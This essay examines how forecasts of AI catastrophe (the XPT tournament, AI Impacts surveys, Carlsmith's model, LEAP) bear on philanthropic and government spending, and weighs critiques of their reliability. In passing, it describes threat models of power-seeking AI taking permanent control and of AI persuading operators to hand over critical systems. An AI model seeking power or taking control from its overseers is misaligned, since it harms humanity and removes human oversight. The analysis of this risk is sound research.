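# How forecasts of AI catastrophe inform philanthropic and government priorities

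## The spending decision and the estimates available for it

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large share of humanity or to leave people permanently without control over their own future. Academics, professional forecasters and staff of AI companies have published such estimates for more than a decade. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that runs forecasting contests and panels, collected several of them in one table. For the period to 2120, they ranged from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, more recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different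 events over different periods. Anyone using the estimates to decide how to spend money has to distinguish between these two causes.

The central philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its first brief review of AI risk dates from 2015. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, argued that "transformative" AI, which would drastically alter the course of civilisation, had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Both pieces appear in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which cautions that the funder has no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. Outsiders therefore can't check its grants against an official probability. Such a funder can buy mostly people's time: technical research on keeping AI systems under control, training for the researchers,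 policy analysis, and forecasting.

A government, like a philanthropist, can pay for research and testing, but it can also issue orders that companies must follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the United States used an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Such an order costs the government very little because companies and their customers bear most of the cost. A government therefore has to decide both how much to spend on research and testing and how much private cost it is willing to impose. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe is relevant to both decisions.

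To set a budget, philanthropists and governments need to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. They can't work this out from the probability of catastrophe alone. Hadshar points to two ways it can diverge from the size of the risk. If nothing anyone does would reduce the risk, its size makes no difference to the budget. And if current spending is small enough, even a low risk may deserve more money.

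### What the numbers are probabilities of

Estimates of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities. An estimate of 5% describes a degree of belief, because there are no comparable past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The person who gives it considers the event as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of twenty. Two people with the same information can hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic error.

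Funders usually apply a probability to a spending decision by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The world has a little over eight billion people, so a 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of them comes to about eight million expected deaths. A programme that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. If two forecasters differ by a factor of ten on the probability but agree on everything else, including the fraction of the risk that the programme removes, their estimates of the programme's value also differ by a factor of ten.

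The other multiplier is the size of the outcome, and people who quote these estimates often fail to distinguish between outcomes of different sizes. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity, which forecasting studies tend to define as at least a tenth of all people within five years. AI extinction is the death of everyone or nearly everyone. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate is the 10% in Hadshar's table, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a future in which people live on indefinitely under AI systems they cannot control. Someone who counts only people now alive will rate extinction about ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity. Those who also count the generations that would never be born will rate extinction as vastly worse, and may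 rate permanent loss of control nearly as bad as extinction.

Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how much harm the question specifies. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run and mostly geopolitical questions, about harm from AI before the end of 2050. The institute reports that their median probability was 70% for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Their median for an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 0.88%, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

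A headline about "catastrophic" AI risk may use a high or a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in successive rounds. Its 272 participants rated only the risks in their own field. According to a summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, they gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if present practice continues. These estimates sound far more alarming than anything a superforecaster has said about 2030, but the study used a low threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A threshold of a tenth of humanity would require some 800 times as many deaths.

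### The tournament

The tournament estimate that funders and officials are most likely to see comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to human survival, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and written explanations with a team, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

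*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. This made it difficult to pay participants for accuracy, so for every date after 2030 the organisers used a method they call reciprocal scoring. Each participant forecast the event and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. The method rewards careful thought about what informed people believe, but nobody can yet test whether it also rewards being right about the year 2100.

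The organisers defined AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people. Hadshar's figures, which come from 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts, give a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. For AI catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of people within five years, the medians by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and of catastrophe at 0.01%, while the AI experts put them at 0.02% and 0.35%.

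The dates matter as much to a funder as the totals. Superforecasters gave extinction by 2050 a 0.03% chance, which puts more than nine-tenths of their estimated risk for the century after that year. The AI experts gave it a 1.1% chance, which puts over a third of their estimated risk before then. A funder who accepts the superforecasters' numbers therefore has decades to learn more before most of the danger arrives, considerably longer than one who accepts the experts' numbers.

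Which risk ranks higher also depends on the threshold. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A government preparing for mass-casualty events and a philanthropist whose priority is preventing extinction could therefore use the same forecasts and rank the two risks in opposite order.

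The teams' written arguments explain part of this. Doubters held that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the effort to reach the millions of people who live in very remote places. They also expected people to defend themselves. Other participants replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote populations is a reason to doubt extinction but hardly a reason to doubt catastrophe, which is consistent with superforecasters rating catastrophe between five and six times as likely as extinction. The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, with some citing recent progress and others citing the field's poor record of predicting its own development.

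Doubt about how soon advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the superforecasters' low estimate. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined here as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the two groups disagree mostly about what would happen once such systems exist.

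Two further results bear on how much weight to give each group. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) tended to give lower numbers themselves. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. If this skill carries over to forecasting the distant future, that is a reason to lean towards the low end, but a weak one. The top fifth of experts is only five people, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may only reflect years of discussing these questions within a small circle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

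The XPT's organisers also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 extra researchers, then a budget of $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. These answers are the part of the XPT most directly relevant to a spending decision. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that the superforecasters, in their later answer on the $50 billion, put nuclear risk first and AI second. People who put the chance of AI extinction at well under 1% still favoured AI for extra money, presumably because they thought the field was underfunded.

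Long argument in the tournament did not bring the two camps together, and neither side moved much in a smaller follow-up, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants, all experts, put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Their medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for any severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics saw a substantial risk of harm from AI but doubted that the worst would happen, especially this century.

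### The survey

Surveys reach many more people than a tournament can but ask far less of them. The main series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023, and 1,580 in the fourth survey, which began in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026.

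The survey question that newspapers quote concerns the chance that future progress in AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives a December 2024 median of 10% and mean of 18.3%. The question is about existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A respondent who thinks AI will take over and keep humanity comfortable but powerless can answer 50% while believing extinction is very unlikely. For this reason, and because the question has no end date, the 10% is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% and does not show that one group is 26 times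 as worried as the other.

AI Impacts has tried other wordings on part of its sample, including one that sets a limit of a hundred years. It also asked every respondent a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other, a similarity that AI Impacts cites in its *FAQ* to defend the result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

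The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 probably overstates how much opinion changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%, and a small shift in responses can move it from one to the other. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question in the 2024 edition, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if about one respondent in a hundred had answered below 10% instead. The mean rose by only two percentage points and is the better guide to whether opinion changed.

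A funder also has reason to look at the mean if it has no idea which respondents are right and gives each the same credence. It should then act on the average of their probabilities, since a few people who say 50% raise the expected harm far more than a few who say 1% lower it. In the 2024 figures, the average is nearly twice the median. The estimates vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

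The survey's respondents may not represent the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at those venues. People with strong feelings about AI risk may also be more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme case of self-selection, in which the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a version of the same question before the talk and gave a mean of 50.5%. The AI Impacts sample is far less skewed, but with a 10% response rate, self-selection could still have had some effect on its results.

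A high probability estimate also does not show what researchers want done. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 sample chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In the same sample, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. A newer survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found more than half of AI researchers in favour of slowing or stopping frontier work. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives poor evidence of a trend. In a separate study of over 4,000 researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern in an open-ended question, though a researcher could give a danger a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

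### The model

A third way to get a number is to break the question into steps, estimate each, and multiply. The leading case is the work of Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understand their own situation, and asked how likely it is that such systems bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070 through seeking power over people. Each of his six premises carries a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

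1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%, for a running total of 52%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy: 40%, which brings the total to 21%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in damaging ways, with harm of, say, more than a trillion dollars: 65%, for a total of 14%.
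5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%, leaving 5.4%.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%, leaving about 5%.

Carlsmith first made the report public in 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The revision is a smaller change of mind than it looks, as is generally true when an estimate is the product of several probabilities. If the first five premises rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and the sixth stays the same, the product is already above 10%. Each increase would seem modest to a reader, but together they double the estimate and the value of any grant that depends on it.

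A funder who finds 5% absurd can use the chain to identify which premise they think is wrong, and the answer affects what to fund. Someone who doubts the third premise thinks that building safe systems is not especially hard, while someone who doubts the fifth expects society to notice and correct the problem in time. The probability also depends heavily on the outcome in question. The first four premises together give a 14% chance of very costly AI misbehaviour, the figure Hadshar sets beside the XPT's catastrophe numbers. The full chain gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, with no claim about how many people die. Carlsmith's total also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon, because the argument concerns only systems that seek power themselves.

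The estimate comes from one analyst, who assigned a subjective probability to each of six premises. Multiplying these probabilities shows how the analyst reached the estimate, but it adds no evidence to the six judgements.

### Figures since 2022

The XPT closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts may be out of date. For AI catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute has newer forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic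 Risk Forecasts* (2026) repeats the expert figures for 2030 and 2050.

Superforecasters' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century has barely changed since 2022, rising from 2.13% to 2.4% over four years in which AI advanced very fast. Their estimate for 2030 is ten times what it was, although less than half of the time to that date remains. The experts' estimate for the century fell from 12% to 5%, but the XPT had only 30 AI experts on this question and LEAP is a different panel, so the fall may not reflect anyone changing their mind. The two groups' estimates for catastrophe now differ by a factor of about two, compared with nearly six in 2022. Descriptions of the groups as an order of magnitude apart refer to the question about extinction.

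No published result on this scale has replaced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction. That estimate still rests on forecasts that participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022.

LEAP also asked for forecasts conditional on how fast AI develops, which are closer to what a government would want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The figure is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The same experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by a factor of five, because the experts were judging a world in which progress happens to be slow,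 which may differ from one in which a government has slowed it.

Readers of LEAP should check exactly what panellists were asked to estimate. In an early report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented a forecast of the share of panellists who would later say that a rapid scenario best matched events as if it were a plain probability. It corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. For the catastrophe questions in the ninth wave, panellists were asked for the likelihood of the event itself.

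Two smaller sources also provide estimates. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an AI calamity with more than a million deaths within ten years at 9.7%. Members' answers ranged from 1% to 40%, and at least one member counted wars fought with AI. The group combined the answers with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than the ordinary average of about 17%. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which several leading language models produce the forecasts. Harford reports its estimates of the chance that AI kills about a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These are close to the human experts' numbers, but the models may have learned from the same published estimates, so the similarity is hard to interpret.

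| Source | Date | Group | Outcome | Horizon | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, in Hadshar | June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% |
| XPT, in Hadshar | June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% |
| XPT, in Hadshar | June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% |
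| XPT, in Hadshar | June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.35%; 5%; 12% |
| AI Impacts survey, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
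| Carlsmith's model | 2021, revised May 2022 | One analyst | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5%; later over 10% |
| Samotsvety | October 2024 | Experienced forecasters | Over a million deaths | Ten years | 9.7% |
| LEAP, in Insider.gr | May–June 2026 | Superforecasters | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die) | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.1%; 0.88%; 2.4% |
| LEAP, in Insider.gr | May–June 2026 | AI experts | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die) | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
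| AIRO, in Harford | 2026 | Language models | About a billion deaths | 2030; 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |

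## Checking whether an estimate can bear the decision

Two Princeton computer scientists make the best-known argument that none of these estimates is reliable enough for a funder or official to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hold that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by showing how often similar events have happened, by deriving the probability from a theory that both sides trust, or by pointing to a good record on other questions. They argue that forecasts of AI extinction fail all three tests. For governments, they add a fourth test, whether officials can explain the forecast to the people burdened by policies based on it.

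Their argument is about public policy. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts helpful. Philanthropists are private decision-makers too, so the fourth test hardly applies to them. The other three still apply, because relying on a bad number can waste private money as easily as public money.

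### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to a possible event that their frequency can be used to estimate its probability. A car insurer, for example, uses past accidents among similar drivers. The insurer has some choice about which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this might change the estimate by only 20% or so. In geopolitics the choice is harder. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous, points out that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015 but could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will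 build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that how unique an event looks depends on the class someone puts it in. Their chapter describes ways to make forecasts of apparently unique geopolitical events more accurate. Unlike forecasters of extinction, though, those forecasters could find out fairly soon whether they had been right.

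In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of possible reference classes for AI. The chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. The highest figures come from what happened to other species when a much more intelligent one appeared, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. His weighted average for this class is a 6.7% risk over fifty years, with a maximum of 67%. The lowest figures come from other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, where even the maximum is 0.056%.

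An estimate of extinction risk based on past inventions depends heavily on the analyst's own choices. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is also zero, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting point, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Under this prior, after *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the next one has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of causing one. That chance is about 6% if the analyst counts seven earlier inventions as threatening and 0.6% if the analyst counts eighty. The range between these figures is close to the one he reports.

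Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That helps explain why two people disagree. It is much less helpful for setting a budget, because a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 spans a factor of more than 1,600 and excludes few of the published estimates.

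More data would not necessarily fix this. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses terrorism as an example. Researchers have death tolls for over 13,000 attacks and a clear statistical relation between an attack's size and its frequency. Extending that relation to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would fall by a factor of 1,000 or more.

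Forecasters who defend numbers for unprecedented events reply that people have to make decisions about such events anyway. Governments plan for nuclear escalation, for example, although nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. These forecasters add that a word like "negligible" still implies a probability but leaves it unclear, so one official may read it as one in a million and another as one in a hundred. A number also lets forecasters say in advance how far some event, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, would change their minds. These are good reasons to write probabilities down, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that giving a probability to a unique event is acceptable in principle. They object to how much weight people put on the number when they make policy.

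### Theories

Estimates of asteroid risk rest on a usable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often much larger ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid risk as the exception among existential risks because it involves a purely physical system.

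They find nothing comparable for AI. Several forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then make further assumptions about how much that is. These assumptions are much shakier than those about asteroids, and they concern only when such systems will arrive, not whether people would lose control of them.

Carlsmith's six-premise argument does address loss of control, but its probabilities are one person's judgements. titotal gives an example of how multiplying probabilities in this way can go wrong. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had six hurdles to clear and a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and Silver's mistake was probably to overlook how much clearing one hurdle raised Trump's chances at the next. Carlsmith formally avoids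 this mistake because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, but it is harder to tell whether he raised the later probabilities enough.

A careful forecaster also has to allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong, and that probability can't be calculated from any model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the final estimate will be a guess even when it is based on a model.

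### Track records and very small probabilities

A forecaster who has neither a reference class nor a theory can still offer past accuracy as a reason for trust. Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so every score is zero or negative and higher is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of −0.36 if it rains, and 0.49 and −1.20 if it stays dry. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

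Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that neither rule can expose someone who exaggerates small risks. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so that a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G:

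1. Only 1% of the events have a true probability below 1%, so G departs from the truth on one forecast in a hundred.
2. On those forecasts F's expected advantage is small, at about 0.0025 under the log score and 0.00003 under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all forecasts, the advantage shrinks a hundredfold, to about 0.000025 and 0.0000003.
4. Luck moves scores around far more than this. The variance of a single score is roughly 0.1 under either rule, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*).
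5. F's advantage becomes visible only when that standard deviation is smaller than the advantage itself. With a floor of ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the log score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, that means a hundred million and a trillion.

The calculation calls for a hundred million forecasts, more than any forecaster will ever make, mostly because it assumes that F and G forecast different events and has to average out differences in luck between the two sets. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Roughly 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of the 1,000 will happen, when on average only five do. A contest with only such rare events would therefore need about a thousand questions.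 That is a lot but feasible, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

The calculation still exposes a problem for forecasts of AI extinction. To show that someone who says 1 in 10,000 should have said 1 in a million, organisers would need about 30,000 independent questions about events that rare. Even then, skill at forecasting coups or freak weather might not carry over to AI. The best evidence that forecasters can handle small probabilities comes from geopolitics. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. But his example of a difference that matters was between 5% and 2%, and the superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction is below 0.4%.

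Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the log score gives forecasters a reason to report high estimates. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, whereas overestimating the chance of a rare event barely worsens the score. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they say more exactly that the best report is the mean of the range, which can be far above the median. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. A funder calculating expected value needs the mean, so for that purpose the estimate isn't inflated.

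The long time horizon is a further obstacle. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is a small fraction of the time left until 2100. The XPT's reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. They worry that it will work less well now that the first tournament's medians are public, since participants in a later one could start from those numbers and barely adjust them.

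### Reasons that officials can give

The fourth test rests on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download. Companies and users who benefit from these models would lose them because of a speculative risk, and the government would owe them an explanation. Citing an expert estimate, such as 3%, would hardly be enough unless the experts could explain how they arrived at it.

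Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing participants' lengthy written reasons, but they found mostly speculation that anyone might produce, such as that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might seek resources in space and leave the Earth alone. After months of argument, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or lower. An official would struggle to explain to a company why it should accept the 12% rather than the 0.25%.

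Some survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. Practised forecasters may give steadier answers than these members of the public, but anyone relying on a survey estimate should still check whether a differently worded question gave a similar answer.

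Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal adds that modesty can also inflate estimates. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years at 5%, because 1% seems overconfident, but the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. These explanations are plausible, but a decision-maker can't use them to work out how much to lower an estimate.

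Forecasts could also be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons to expect this. They argue that people are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so those people bear the burden of proof. One reader objected in a comment that if the forecasts are as unreliable as the essay claims, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or in their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The objection is sound. Their rule about who must prove their case before the state restricts anyone is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

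They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The two requirements can conflict, since a measure cheap enough to be worthwhile when the risk is one in a million may be far too weak when it is 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters less that every reasonable person accepts a forecast when less is at stake, such as when a government is only preparing for economic disruption. By the same reasoning, a government could fund safety research or emergency planning on weaker evidence than it would need to ban a product.

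Another reader's comment raises a problem with using a low estimate to argue against spending. Forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect them, but they can't leave human action out of an estimate of AI risk, because people build the systems and try to make them controllable as they go. Forecasters who give a low number may be assuming that companies and governments will take precautions. An official who cited that number as a reason to drop those precautions would remove one of the reasons it was low.

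### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but some shorter-term forecasts by the same people have resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record is some evidence of future accuracy. Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced LEAP.

The XPT had 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

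| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

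Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every measure. How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' forecasts implied about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same general improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, which had about a 2% chance on the reading most generous to the superforecasters.

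The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

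This record gives a funder little basis for choosing between the superforecasters' estimate of extinction and the experts'. The institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The people who had been most accurate so far were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

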